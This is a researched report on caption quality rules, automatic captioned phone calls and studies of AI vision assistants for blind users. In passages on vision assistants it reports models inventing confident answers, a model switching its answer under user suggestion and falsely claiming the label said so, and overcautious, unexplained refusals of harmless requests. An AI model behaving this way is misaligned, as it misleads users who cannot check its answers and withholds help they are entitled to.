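Asterisks show that a word is missing, whereas deleting the word can make an angry sentence look polite. Either way, everyone else in the conversation has heard it. A school may have good reasons to discourage swearing, but masking it only in the captions hides it only from the deaf students. Caption readers should therefore be able to turn masking on or off, even when an employer or school sets the default. The FCC's television captioning rule doesn't mention swear words specifically, but it requires captions to match the spoken words and reproduce intentional slang, which leaves little room for masking a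 word that viewers can hear.

### What American television rules require

The FCC's *Closed Captioning of Video Programming* (2014) introduced four "non-quantitative" standards for caption quality. They apply to both human and automatic captions.

| Standard | What captions must do | What the FCC considers for live programs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Match the words in order, with correct spelling, punctuation and numbers; identify speakers, music and sound effects that viewers can't see | Whether errors kept viewers from following the program |
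| Synchronicity | Start and end with the speech, at a readable speed | Whether the delay was as short as technically feasible |
| Completeness | Run from the beginning of the program to the end | Whether steps were taken to stop late captions being cut off by a commercial or the next program |
| Placement | Leave faces and important text uncovered | The type of program |

Completeness has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Captions that skip every third sentence but run until the closing credits would count as complete but inaccurate.

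The rules also include voluntary best practices, which calculate accuracy as

accuracy = (total words − errors) / total words

To show how caption accuracy is calculated, the FCC gives the example of a program with 7,000 words and 70 errors, which is 99% accurate. That figure is only an example, and companies that follow the best practices choose their own minimum. The FCC also overlooks errors that it considers trivial in the circumstances.

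The FCC mostly leaves testing to the industry. Program makers certify that they meet the standards or follow the best practices, which include having live captioning companies audit samples of their work. Viewers have 60 days to complain, and a distributor normally has 30 days to respond. If the FCC sees a continuing pattern of problems, it can demand a plan to fix them and spot checks, and eventually impose fines. Viewers can't sue under these rules.

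TDI, an American organization for deaf and hard-of-hearing people, joined others in 2019 in asking the FCC for numerical standards for live captions and guidance on automatic ones. They reported serious problems with accuracy, timing, completeness and placement, though they saw potential in speech recognition. *Reply Comments of the National Association of Broadcasters* (2019) argues that the requested measures are unnecessary because the existing rules have "yielded high-quality captions". Thompson and colleagues' results make that hard to accept for current live television, because delays were long and few captions reached an NER of 98. But the same results show why the FCC would struggle to choose a numerical standard.

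Most recently, in August 2026, the FCC's *Closed Captioning of Video Programming* (2026) exempted many program makers from registering and certifying separately when their channel or network does so for them. It left the duty to caption and the quality standards unchanged.

A separate rule, which the FCC approved in July 2024, gives television makers and cable and satellite companies two years to make the settings for how captions look "readily accessible", according to the Hearing Loss Association of America (HLAA). In Thompson and colleagues' study, nearly half of the participants moved the captions and most changed the text size or line length, so easy access to these settings should help many viewers.

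### Telephone calls captioned by software

Internet captioned telephone service lets people who can speak but have difficulty hearing listen to a caller and read captions at the same time. A national fund pays the providers. Originally a human assistant helped produce the captions, but the FCC's *IP CTS Modernization and Reform* (2018) allowed software to produce them without one.

Providers adopted the software gradually. In April 2021, the FCC let ClearCaptions offer fully automatic captions on condition that the service met minimum standards in actual use (FCC, 2021). According to the FCC's *CaptionCall Certified to Provide IP CTS Using Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021), CaptionCall started in a more limited way, using software when no human assistant was available.

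The fund now pays providers $1.40 a minute for calls captioned with a human assistant and $1.05 for calls captioned automatically, according to the FCC's *Internet-Based Telecommunications Relay Service Modernization* (2026). The FCC's *TRS Fund Support for Internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service Compensation* (2024) set separate payment formulas so that providers would still have a reason to employ human assistants.

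The World Federation of the Deaf (WFD) and the International Federation of Hard of Hearing People (IFHOH) oppose replacing human operators with automatic speech recognition, which they call "still premature" for that purpose in their undated joint statement, *Automatic speech recognition in telephone relay services and in captioning services*. They cite poor phone lines, background noise, and names and technical terms that a recognizer hasn't learned, and they are especially concerned about emergency calls. They would accept automatic services only with verifiable evidence of quality and strong support from users.

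Speech recognizers have improved since the events in the statement, which date from around 2018, and viewers in Thompson and colleagues' study rated automatic captions at least as highly as television's. But clear studio speech is easier to recognize than speech on a bad phone line, so the demand for verifiable evidence is still reasonable. The FCC's older *Mandatory minimum standards* (2021) offer little help, because they require human assistants to be competent in typing, grammar and spelling, a requirement that doesn't measure how often software drops a "not".

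The FCC has been working on a replacement for years. Its *Captioned Telephone Services Quality Metrics* (2021) proposed adding measures of accuracy and delay, along with rules for testing them. In 2024, MITRE's working group reported that captioned calls still had no such standards. Its members unanimously wanted thresholds that apply equally to humans and software, and most supported using WER until something better is available. The television results suggest that using WER could favor software for reasons users don't notice or care about. In January 2026, the FCC said it was still developing numerical standards.

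In the meantime, approval depends largely on what providers report. In March 2026, the FCC's *Grant of Certification for ClearCaptions, LLC* (2026) approved the company's human and automatic captions for five years, after the agency reviewed its application, annual reports and other information. The company must keep meeting the minimum standards and file a report every year, and the FCC may inspect its offices without warning. The published decision gives no error rate or delay for either kind of caption.

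In its January proposal, the FCC asks whether an independent organization or the providers themselves should test a related service, in which users type their side of the call and read the other. It also asks whether accuracy standards should be stricter for this service than for captioned calls, because most of its users rely entirely on the text. There is a good case for stricter standards, since a person who hears nothing can't catch a caption error by ear, as someone with partial hearing may do when the caption reads "can" instead of "can't".

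## Vision assistants and the errors blind users cannot see

A blind person who photographs a medicine label can't compare an app's answer with the label itself. Apps such as Be My AI and Microsoft's Seeing AI send the photo to a multimodal large language model, which takes in images as well as text. The user hears the model's description and can then ask questions about the photo.

A photo of a medicine bottle on a kitchen counter contains hundreds of facts, and a spoken answer has room for only a few. The developer's instructions influence which ones the model includes, but until the user asks a question, the model has to predict what she wants to know. Researchers at Cornell University built an app called VisionPal for a study and instructed its model to produce one sentence that was "very likely useful" and left out anything obvious to a blind person.

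Suppose a blind user asks a vision assistant how many tablets to take. If it replies "An orange bottle with a white cap", she will notice at once that this description, though true, doesn't help, and she can ask another question. "Take two tablets" is the kind of fact she needs, but if the label reads "Take one tablet", she can't tell from the reply that the dose is wrong.

Tests of these models can miss unhelpful answers. *PAVE* (2026), which describes a method for training models to answer blind people's questions about video, criticizes existing tests for mainly rewarding agreement with a reference answer. A generic answer can be broadly correct but omit spatial detail the user needs for the task. The developers therefore rewrote the reference answers for a set of real questions to reflect research on blind people's preferences.

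### Two weeks of everyday use

For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people the VisionPal app for two weeks each between October and December 2024. The app ran on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The participants were 19 to 75 years old and had all used similar apps before. The researchers encouraged them to use VisionPal for whatever they needed, but told them not to make critical decisions based on its answers alone.

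The participants used it 551 times, and about two-thirds of those uses were in homes. They identified groceries, read mail and checked whether food was cooked. One woman used it while on a treadmill to make sure her guide dog was still nearby.

The researchers compared each description with its photo and counted the hallucinations. A description scored 3 with no hallucinations, 2 with one, and 1 with two or more. The average was 2.91, and 91.8% of the descriptions had no hallucinations. In the group's earlier study of an app with an older captioning model, the average was 1.96 out of 3, but the top score required a description to match how a person would describe the scene. The new scale doesn't measure omissions, and a single-sentence description leaves little room for mistakes.

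The app did much worse when people asked questions. Participants asked 626 questions. The researchers judged that 549 could be answered from the photo, and they sorted the app's responses to those into seven categories.

| Response | What it means | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Answers the whole question without errors | 311 | 57% |
| Partially correct | Leaves something out but adds nothing false | 35 | 6% |
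| Partially incorrect | Mixes true and false information | 43 | 8% |
| Incorrect | Contains only false information | 79 | 14% |
| Abstained | States that the app can't provide the information | 59 | 11% |
| Ignored | Gives only unrelated information | 4 | 1% |
| No response | Technical failure | 18 | 3% |

To agree on standards, three researchers coded two participants' diaries together before dividing up the rest. One of them then reviewed all the codes.

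The app gave false information in 122 responses, which is 22.2% of the answerable questions, or 26% of the 468 that it tried to answer. Both figures exclude the 77 questions that couldn't be answered from the photo, for which any definite answer would have been a guess.

Participants' ratings barely reflected these errors. Average satisfaction was 4.13 out of 5 and average trust was 3.76. Only 26 of 446 completed surveys had one of the two lowest trust ratings, typically because the participant had discovered a mistake. One participant asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mold, and the app answered that none was visible, but a friend nearby could see some. Another gave the lowest satisfaction rating after the app misread an airplane seat number, which caused confusion during boarding.

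### Numbers and small print

VisionPal was best at describing visible features such as color, with 77.1% of answers correct. It was less reliable when participants asked it to confirm something (68.3%) or identify an object (57.9%). Questions about where things were had one of the highest error rates, at nearly a third.

Reading text and graphics was the most common request and had the most errors. Of 156 such requests, the app answered 64 correctly or partially correctly, gave false information for 54 and abstained on 28. Many of the mistakes were in numbers, including cooking times, oven temperatures and medicine doses (200 mg instead of 100 mg, for example). A wrong number was hard to notice because the rest of the answer could be accurate.

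Most of the app's refusals to read text involved content that the model treated as sensitive, including some that it could read. When text was unreadable, the app still tried to give a confident answer. Its refusals were therefore a poor guide to whether it could read the text.

Gonzalez Penuela's group suspects that the cause lies in the models' training, in which people rate sample answers and may prefer a plausible one to an admission of uncertainty, but the study didn't test this. Newer models probably misread fewer labels than a version from August 2024, but nobody seems to have repeated the diary study with one.

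### What to do when the picture is unclear

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues propose nine behaviors for a good visual assistant. Five concern communication and privacy, such as asking about the user's goal and avoiding emotional language. The other four apply when the assistant is unsure:

- **Help with the photo.** The assistant asks the user to turn a can slowly until she hears a sound.
- **Give a best guess with a caveat.** It describes what appears to be a chocolate cake and advises checking the label for nuts.
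- **State its confidence.** It is "moderately confident" that some fruit is ripe and suggests checking how soft it is and how it smells.
- **Hand over.** It admits that it lacks the instructions for a device and suggests asking a specialist.

The study didn't test whether these proposals reduce mistakes. The cake example also shows how easily good advice can assume the user can see, since a blind user would probably need the same assistant to read the label.

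People disagree about whether an unsure assistant should guess. One participant in the diary study wanted at least a best estimate with a caveat. But a participant in a study of live video said he would rather have no information than misleading information. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of navigation aids for blind people, recommends giving only verifiable visual facts.

Whether the assistant should guess depends on whether the user can check the guess and what happens if it is wrong. A guess about a peach's ripeness does little harm because a blind user can squeeze the peach before eating it. But she can't feel the difference between "100 mg" and "200 mg" on a label, so the assistant should ask for another photo or suggest a person who can read it.

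Stating confidence also helps only if the stated level reflects how often the assistant is right. If an assistant is "moderately confident" both about doses it reads correctly 95% of the time and about doses it reads correctly half the time, the user can't use the phrase to decide which answers to check.

### How people check without sight

Two studies of earlier systems show how blind people deal with errors. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people for *Misfitting With AI* in September and October 2023. All of them used Seeing AI, which the researchers class as traditional computer vision. Seven also used Be My AI, then a new feature based on GPT-4.

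Many errors in text are easy to notice because the result sounds wrong. One participant heard "Heetos" and knew that the bag contained Cheetos. Another was used to hearing web addresses end in "dot corn" because the app misread m as r and n. But when Seeing AI read "10/01" on a work document as October 1 instead of January 10, the result sounded reasonable.

Participants also used touch and sound. One participant could often tell canned beans from tomatoes by shaking the can. Another felt the packaging of a supposed ice pop and recognized corn on the cob. For important matters, participants often asked sighted people they trusted. To test an office phone number that Be My AI had read out, one participant called it and reached the school counselor's line instead.

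Some people compared descriptions from different apps. This could reveal an error without showing what the object was, as when one app identified an object as a clock and another as a hat. A check can also confirm a description that seemed wrong. One teacher doubted Be My AI's description of a vending machine in the staff room until a colleague confirmed it was there.

Challenging the assistant is a poor test of whether it is right. Be My AI described one participant's white cane as a hiking pole and kept doing so after the participant questioned it. In a later study, ChatGPT correctly identified the scent of a spray bottle as ruby grapefruit. When the user asked whether it was peppermint citrus, ChatGPT changed its answer to peppermint citrus and claimed that this scent was on the label.

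Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, measured how many errors people caught. Twelve blind and low-vision participants each photographed 15 grocery products at home, then repeated the task. They heard a product name from a recognizer trained on those products and decided whether the name was right.

The app could also respond "Don't know". It did so if the probability of its best guess was below 0.4 or if its entropy, a measure of how widely it spread its bets, was above 2.0:

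entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the app gives to product i. This rule works poorly for two similar cans. If the app gives apricot sparkling water a probability of 0.55 and mango 0.45, the entropy is at most 1.0, whether the logarithm is natural or base 2, so the app would announce "apricot" although its probability for mango is almost as high.

In the experiment mentioned earlier, the recognizer was right 76% of the time, and people caught only about half of its errors (49% on average). They did no better with practice, noticing 51% in the first round and 46% in the second, although they took about 2.5 seconds less to decide. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were certain or very certain 84% of the time, compared with 90% when they accepted a right one. Eight of the 12 participants did not find errors difficult to identify.

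A participant could easily tell diced tomatoes from chicken broth because the broth moved like a liquid. Similar cans were harder to tell apart. One participant realized that something was wrong only after the app had identified both flavors of sparkling water as apricot. When the app returned "Don't know", participants most often turned the object to show another side, which can help when the product name is out of view.

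### One medicine label, several checks

A medicine label is harder to check than a can of tomatoes. Suppose a round bottle is labeled "100 mg tablets. Take one twice a day. Do not drink alcohol," but the assistant reads out, "200 mg tablets. Take one twice a day with food." It has changed the strength, omitted the alcohol warning and invented an instruction about food.

| Check | Wrong strength | Missing alcohol warning | Invented "with food" |
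|---|---|---|---|
| Touch, smell or shaking | Missed, unless she knows the tablets by feel | Missed | Missed |
| Asking again about the same photo | Missed if the model repeats its mistake | Missed unless she asks about warnings | Missed if the model repeats its mistake |
| A second photo | Caught if glare had hidden the number | Caught if the warning is now in view and the assistant reads it | May be caught |
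| Another app | Caught if that app reads the number correctly | Caught if that app reads the whole label | Caught if that app reads only what is there |
| Asking a sighted person, "What strength is it?" | Probably caught | Missed | Missed |
| Asking a sighted person to read the whole label | Probably caught | Probably caught | Probably caught |

The assistant omitted the alcohol warning, so the user has no reason to ask about it, and every check except the last could miss the omission. She could reduce this risk by asking for the complete text and any warnings each time, even when she wants only the dose.

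The bottle's shape adds to the problem. One person Alharbi and colleagues interviewed had to keep turning a prescription bottle because the text wrapped around it. A second photo therefore helps mainly if it shows a different part of the label. Once a pharmacist or a trusted person has read the whole label, a braille sticker on the bottle would save her from repeating the process every day.

### When two apps agree

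Two apps may agree on the wrong strength because they use similar models. According to Gonzalez Penuela's group, Seeing AI and Be My AI have both used models like GPT-4V, a predecessor of the one in VisionPal. These models may have learned from similar pictures and text, and an unclear photo gives both apps the same poor input.

Suppose each app misreads the strength in 10% of photos. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 1% of photos. Even if they always made the same mistake in those photos, an answer they agreed on would be wrong only about 1.2% of the time.

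Now suppose that glare hides the number in 8% of photos, and both apps then guess the same wrong strength. On the remaining photos, each app errs independently 2% of the time. Each app is still wrong in about 10% of photos, but when they agree, their answer is now wrong about 8% of the time, so the second app hardly makes the answer safer. A new photo without the glare would help more, even with the same app.

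*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) presents a tool that automates this kind of comparison. The tool has three models each describe a photo three times, then summarizes where the nine descriptions agree and differ. In a test, 15 blind and low-vision people identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with the tool as with a single description. All but one preferred seeing the variations.

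Participants also rated the descriptions as less reliable when they saw the variations. This helps if they become wary of the false claims, but it helps less if they also doubt the true ones. The tool can't reveal an error that all nine descriptions share. If the glare causes all three models to wrongly read "200 mg", the summary will show complete agreement. A figure such as "eight out of nine" measures how often the models agree, which can differ from the chance that they are right.

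An assistant could instead state its confidence. Chen and colleagues describe earlier research that turned a model's internal probability into phrases such as "there's a small chance I could be wrong". But many commercial models don't give app developers access to these probabilities. A single figure would also help little with a long description, because the color of the bottle may be certain while the dose is doubtful.

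Blind users are divided about confidence ratings. In the 2023 interviews, one person said a low score would prompt them to find someone to read the document. Another did not want extra information and cared only whether the app worked. A third doubted that an app could calculate its accuracy without the original document to compare against.

### Braille, languages and unfamiliar objects

Many standard tests use clear photos taken by sighted people and short questions in English. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025), a study by researchers in Copenhagen and Edinburgh, surveyed people with visual impairments, then tested 13 freely available models on the tasks those people described.

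Reading braille from a photo requires making out tiny dots from light and shadow, and most of the models struggled with it, though targeted training helped. They were more reliable at recognizing everyday objects than at recognizing the assistive equipment many blind people use. Several described pictures from different cultures reasonably well in general terms but missed names, symbols or text. Some replied in English to questions in other languages.

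The earlier interviews contain similar examples. Seeing AI described a crowned dancer on a participant's Cambodian T-shirt as an animal. Another participant tried to read an English translation of the Quran printed beside the Arabic, and the app failed on both languages.

The researchers also asked the models about videos filmed by blind and low-vision people. Some questions couldn't be answered from the video, and the correct response was to say so. LLaVA-Video, one of the two best models overall, was right on 78.2% of descriptive questions and 63.4% of spatial ones, but only 7.7% of unanswerable ones. LLaVA-NeXT-Video did worse on the answerable questions but slightly better on the unanswerable ones, at 13.4%. A user who chose between these two by average score would get the one more likely to invent an answer.

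Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, said that "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers" in an interview for *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026). The researchers tested open models from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date for current commercial assistants. The test is still useful because it counts admitting ignorance as a correct answer.

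### Live video and warnings nobody asked for

With live video, an assistant can help the user get a clearer image before it answers. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT's video mode, released in December 2024, with eight blind or visually impaired people. When one participant held up a chocolate bar, ChatGPT asked him to tilt it away from the light to reduce the glare. He did, and ChatGPT read the label.

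At other times, ChatGPT filled gaps with general knowledge. When a participant asked about the calories in some juice cartons, it said a serving typically had 150 to 170, although these cartons had 35 or 100. Another participant asked for the ingredients in two seasonings, but the sides of the bottles she was showing had no ingredient list. ChatGPT described what such seasonings usually contain, then asked whether she could read the label herself. Some of that answer may have been true, but a user with a food allergy would need to know that it didn't come from the bottles.

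The assistant also failed to speak up at the right time. ChatGPT said it would tell one participant when the main label on a spice bottle came into view, but he turned the bottle all the way around and heard nothing. Another had to ask 18 times whether ChatGPT could see an umbrella before finding it. Silence is especially hard to interpret because it can mean either that the path is clear or that the assistant has missed an obstacle.

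*VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 761 videos lasting about 47 hours in total, and 94% of the footage comes from visually impaired people. The models have to answer questions, guide a user through a task, and warn of hazards, such as steps, without being asked. They also have to recognize when the camera view has become unreliable and tell the user to adjust it.

To score warnings, the researchers gave the model a fixed choice between speaking and staying silent, and calculated the probability of each for every frame. A model that warned constantly would catch every step but would be useless on a busy sidewalk. Current models had the most trouble with unprompted warnings. Someone has to decide which events deserve a warning, and in this test trained annotators decided, guided partly by comments that users had left on the videos.

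A narrower system can sometimes do better. *From White Canes to Edge AI* describes a test in which people used smart glasses to reach for an object. A system that ran locally and gave directions through stereo sound was faster than a cloud-based vision-language model and less likely to send them the wrong way.

### Warnings and human help in existing products

Some products already tell users when a photo is poor. By 2023, Be My AI sometimes reported that a user had not taken the picture properly or that something was in the way. Users wanted this feedback while they were aiming the camera, along with advice on how to improve the picture. Seeing AI announced which edges of a document were visible, but users had to work out which way to move the phone and how far. The app Voice Dream Scanner played a tone that became louder and steadier as the picture improved.

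Alharbi's group reported in 2024 that commercial vision assistants didn't offer confidence ratings. ChatGPT's video mode displayed a general warning not to use it for live navigation or for decisions affecting health or safety, but the warning disappeared quickly and the blind participants' screen readers couldn't read it.

Be My Eyes, the service that includes Be My AI, also connects users with sighted volunteers, and Aira provides trained agents for a fee. A user who suspects an error can call a volunteer or an agent. But if the assistant has confidently read out the wrong dose, she may see no reason to call, so the assistant would need to suggest it, preferably by offering to connect her directly. Chang and colleagues report that when ChatGPT instead advised one participant to check a sign or ask someone nearby, she felt that this could seem dismissive to a blind person.

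None of these studies compared how many mistakes people made with and without such warnings or offers of human help. In November 2026, *From White Canes to Edge AI* still listed handover to a human and clear statements about dark or blurred images among proposals for how assistants should behave.

Researchers running a trial would need to count the correct answers that users lose as well as the errors they avoid. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions about medicine labels, 80 correctly and 20 incorrectly. A new version refers the 25 questions with the lowest confidence scores to a volunteer. The assistant would have answered 15 of those incorrectly, so the other 10 calls are unnecessary. Among the 75 answers it still gives, 5 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 20% to about 7%. If the confidence scores were no better than chance, only about 5 of the 25 referred questions would have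 been answered incorrectly, and the error rate among the rest would still be about 20%.

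## What vision assistants decline to tell blind users

A vision assistant may also leave something out because its developer has decided users shouldn't hear it. Jonathan Mosen, a blind man who runs an employment agency, had early access to Be My AI, which used OpenAI's GPT-4. It told him which hotel dispenser held the shampoo and what a woman in a social media photo was wearing. Then it stopped describing faces, citing privacy, according to a New York Times report that the Deccan Herald carried in July 2023. Mosen felt he should have the same access to information as a sighted person.

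### How the faces disappeared and came back

Michael Buckley, who heads Be My Eyes, promised on OpenAI's page about its partnership with the service that people could keep questioning the tool for "whatever the user wants or needs". The test group had grown to 16,000 by September 2023, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which describes the model's risks and safeguards. Testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of people they met, people in social media posts and themselves. One wrote gratefully about hearing descriptions of relatives who had died.

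That month the app began rejecting any image that contained a face. David Redmond, a blind user who wrote about it for the charity Vision Ireland, recalls arguments "at boiling point" in Facebook groups. On September 18, in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), Be My Eyes attributed the restriction to OpenAI's engine and to "legitimate privacy considerations", but sided with the users. It asked for basic descriptions of faces and left identifying people for later because of the legal issues. The next morning the app was describing faces again. Redmond asked the head of Be My Eyes what had happened, but was told only that the feature was working.

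### What OpenAI restricted

OpenAI worried that its model would become a face-recognition tool. The model could recognize some public figures, and Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at the company, told the New York Times that it might also mistake one technology executive for another. Illinois and Europe require companies to get people's consent before using their biometric data, such as a faceprint. OpenAI also worried about biased judgments. When testers asked an early version to advise a woman in a picture, it focused on her weight.

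The rules at launch separated several kinds of question. Applied to a woman on a train, they work roughly like this:

| Question | What the answer requires | OpenAI's position in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What does she look like? | Visible features, such as gray hair and a red coat | Working to allow it in Be My AI |
| How old is she? What race is she? | A guess at a sensitive trait | Refuse in most cases |
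| What is her job? Is she dangerous? | A conclusion that the picture can't support | Refuse |
| Who is she? | Her identity | Refuse |

In OpenAI's tests, the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people and 100% of requests for unsupported conclusions. These figures don't measure how often it also refused harmless requests, such as a question about the color of a woman's coat.

In practice, Be My AI's descriptions included more than the table suggests. For *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), Xie, Yu and colleagues interviewed 14 of the app's users and collected 50 of its descriptions, 28 of them from posts published between September 2023 and March 2024. The app described people as "East Asian" or in their "late twenties or early thirties". OpenAI may have restricted Be My AI less than its other products, or the refusals, which the system card calls "imperfect", may have failed.

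The app took one person's hair to be short because their ponytail was hidden, and guessed their gender wrong. It called another person "an old woman" because of her gray hair, and the participant who reported this would have preferred "a woman with grey hair".

### A stranger on a train

A blind passenger hears someone sit down opposite her and asks her phone who is there. A sighted passenger would see at a glance that it is a gray-haired woman in a red coat, smiling. Lachi, a legally blind recording artist, wants to be told gender and race as well, because they help in finding a friend in a crowd.

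The woman in the red coat has accepted that people will look at her, but she hasn't agreed to let a stranger photograph her and send the picture to a company. Redmond compares the dispute with taxis, where a blind passenger's right to bring a guide dog outweighs the driver's objection to animals. But a taxi driver has chosen to serve the public, and carrying a guide dog doesn't create a record of the driver's face. The comparison would be stronger if the phone analyzed the picture itself and then deleted it. The 21 blind people interviewed for *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (Sharma, Ide and colleagues, 2025) also suggested processing on the device and guarantees that companies would keep nothing.

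Processing on the phone wouldn't prevent wrong guesses, and the stranger can't correct a description she never hears. If a model guessed gender correctly 95% of the time, a commuter who asked about 20 people would, on average, hear one of them misdescribed. Sighted passengers make such mistakes too, but they can look again. An assistant could reduce the problem by describing visible features first ("short gray hair, a beard") and guessing gender only if asked. It would still choose which features to mention, as when Be My AI described someone's hair to Redmond as messy.

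### A friend's photo and the user's own face

A friend who sends a photo wants the user to know what is in it, so the objection about consent is much weaker. The friend may not expect an AI company to receive a copy, however. The user can also catch some errors because she already knows her friend's age and gender.

Refusing to guess ages could even harm someone's privacy. One woman in Sharma and colleagues' study doesn't post pictures of her child, so before sharing a photo she asks an app whether there is a child in it. OpenAI restricts age estimates to protect privacy, but a strict ban would block her question.

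When a user photographs her own face, nobody else's consent is at stake. Yet in *Big flaw with Meta AI and the glasses* (Perez, 2024), a user of Meta's Ray-Ban glasses reports that they refused to give the color of the shirt in a picture taken in a mirror. An assistant can't easily tell whether the face is the user's, but it could take her word for it. If she lied, she would get a description of somebody else's shirt, which would do little harm. The assistant could still make a wrong or demeaning judgment, and that may matter most here because the user would be hearing it about herself.

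### Names and smart glasses

Products differ in what they tell blind users about other people. In *Can Meta Glasses Guide the Blind?*, Lachi found that Meta's glasses described clothes, hair color, facial hair and even the brand of someone's shoes, but refused or gave no answer when she asked about gender or race. *AI Glasses for Vision*, BriteAI's sales page for a rival product, advertises recognition of friends and "subtle expressions", but this is the company's own claim and is little evidence of how often the glasses are right.

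In June 2026, researchers found code in the app for Meta's glasses that could turn faces into biometric signatures and identify people in public. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, confirmed the finding, and Meta removed the code in an update on June 5. The app was on more than 50 million phones, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026), but Meta had not activated the feature and called it exploratory. The Next Web reports that Meta didn't answer when asked whether it was building the feature for blind people.

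*For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought* (Aboulafia, 2026) cites reporting that, according to an internal memo, Meta planned to introduce face recognition first to people attending a conference for the blind. Aboulafia, who works on disability rights at the Center for Democracy & Technology, calls this use of accessibility a "Trojan horse". Blind people can be bystanders too, and they can't see the small light that shows when someone's glasses are recording.

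The equal-access argument supports less than Meta's feature would have provided. A sighted person can recognize her friends and a few celebrities, but she can't tell a stranger's name from his face. The argument would therefore justify glasses that recognize people who have agreed to let the wearer store their faces, but not a search of everyone with a public Instagram account, which Aboulafia describes as one possible version of the feature.

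### Refusals and silences

A user who knows that an assistant is withholding something can rephrase the question, try another app, call a volunteer or complain. The testers in 2023 knew that descriptions of faces were missing, and their angry complaints put pressure on Be My Eyes within days.

When a vision assistant omits something without saying so, a blind user may not know that anything is missing and so can't object. Captions that delete a swear word instead of masking it have the same effect. One of the people Xie and colleagues interviewed said that Be My AI described a short-haired woman as "a person". The description may have reflected a rule about gender or uncertainty about hers, and the listener couldn't tell which. Lachi had a similar experience when Meta's glasses read a street sign but not a license plate at the same distance. She wondered whether Meta had made a deliberate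 choice, though the plate may simply have been harder to read. Meta didn't respond when Consumer Reports, which published her test, offered it the chance.

OpenAI's tests encouraged refusals that reveal little. The company measured the style of refusals as well as their number, and counted only short ones as correct. For requests that called for an unsupported conclusion, the share of refusals in the correct style rose from 7.5% to 50%. The example reply in the system card is "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." A blind user who hears this doesn't learn whether the problem is the question, the photo or a rule. A slightly longer reply would be much more useful: "I don't estimate age, but her hair is gray. A volunteer may be able to tell you more."

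A vision assistant can't list everything it leaves out, but it can tell users what it leaves out because of a rule. Hearing all the rules with every photo would be tedious, so the assistant could explain them once and mention a rule again when a user's question involves it.

### Guessing why the user is asking

A developer who writes a rule about faces has to imagine why someone would ask about them. Assistants are poor at guessing such reasons, even for household objects. In one example from Xie and colleagues, Be My AI accurately described the eggs in a frying pan and the things around it, but the user had to ask whether any shell had fallen in. Another participant photographed a thermostat and learned that it was on the wall, but not what temperature it was set to.

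One participant complained that the assistant "doesn't know what to focus on." Asking a narrower question often helped, but sometimes the answer was still unhelpful. When a woman asked for more information about the center piece of a nine-piece puzzle, the assistant told her that it was square, like many of the others. Human helpers did better because they could work out the user's goal and stay until she reached it. *Emerging Practices for Large Multimodal Model (LMM) Assistance* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a volunteer who read a thermostat at 69 degrees, asked what the user wanted, and talked her through turning it to 71.

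The problem seems to have persisted. *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports on a University of Maryland study in which Be My AI often gave long answers instead of the specific information people needed.

Be My AI also usually ended its descriptions with an unrequested interpretation, such as a "cozy and cheerful holiday vibe", and it described a sleeping cat as peaceful and happy. One participant wanted "only the facts". Another liked having an interpretation of her dogs' moods but wanted to be able to change it. A single default can't suit both, and the same is probably true of descriptions of people.

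### Nudity, injuries and medical images

A blind writer recalls in Disability Debrief's *A scrambled breakfast* that when the photo-description app TapTapSee used human volunteers, its users had to promise not to send "any lewd or prohibited content". That rule protected the volunteers from unwanted pictures. Software doesn't need this protection, but there are other reasons to screen pictures, including that some show children or were taken without consent. OpenAI's system card mentions tools that detect explicit uploads.

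Such a filter can also stop a blind person from checking a picture of herself. One woman in Sharma and colleagues' study uses AI to make sure there isn't a bra hanging behind her in a photo. She used to send such pictures to her mother or a friend. If someone checks whether her clothing has slipped and the app returns a general error, she can't tell whether the photo shows too much or the upload failed. A message that the app had detected nudity would at least answer her question.

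The main reason to decline to interpret medical images is that the answer may be wrong. Medically trained testers found that GPT-4V sometimes gave both correct and incorrect answers to the same question, and could confuse left and right on a scan. OpenAI judged it unfit for any medical purpose. Yet Sharma and colleagues found people using AI to read pregnancy tests and mammograms despite its limited accuracy, because they didn't want to show them to another person.

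An assistant could describe what is visible and leave the diagnosis to a professional. This works fairly well for a cut, where the user may need to know how large it is and whether the redness has spread. A pregnancy test is harder, because describing the lines also gives the result. If the assistant misses a faint second line, a woman may wrongly conclude that she isn't pregnant. But refusing to answer would force her to show the test to somebody else. It would be more helpful to describe the lines, warn her that a faint one is easy to miss, and let her decide whether privacy is worth the risk of a wrong reading.

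### AI as a mirror

Milagros Costabel, a blind journalist, wrote for the BBC about using Be My Eyes to check her skin after applying skin-care products. According to *Pitfalls in Assistive Models for the Blind*, a summary of her article, the app told her that her skin fell short of an "almost perfect example" of reflective skin. It also suggested that a shorter jaw would bring her face closer to what is "objectively considered beautiful in your culture".

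A camera can measure the length of a jaw, but calling it too long requires a standard, and Costabel hadn't chosen one. The word "objectively" adds to the problem by presenting the standard as a fact. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) compares 51,300 AI-generated faces with 89,435 photographs of real people, using three scoring models trained on ratings from different populations. The paper treats the scores as measures of particular standards and doesn't claim that any one standard is true.

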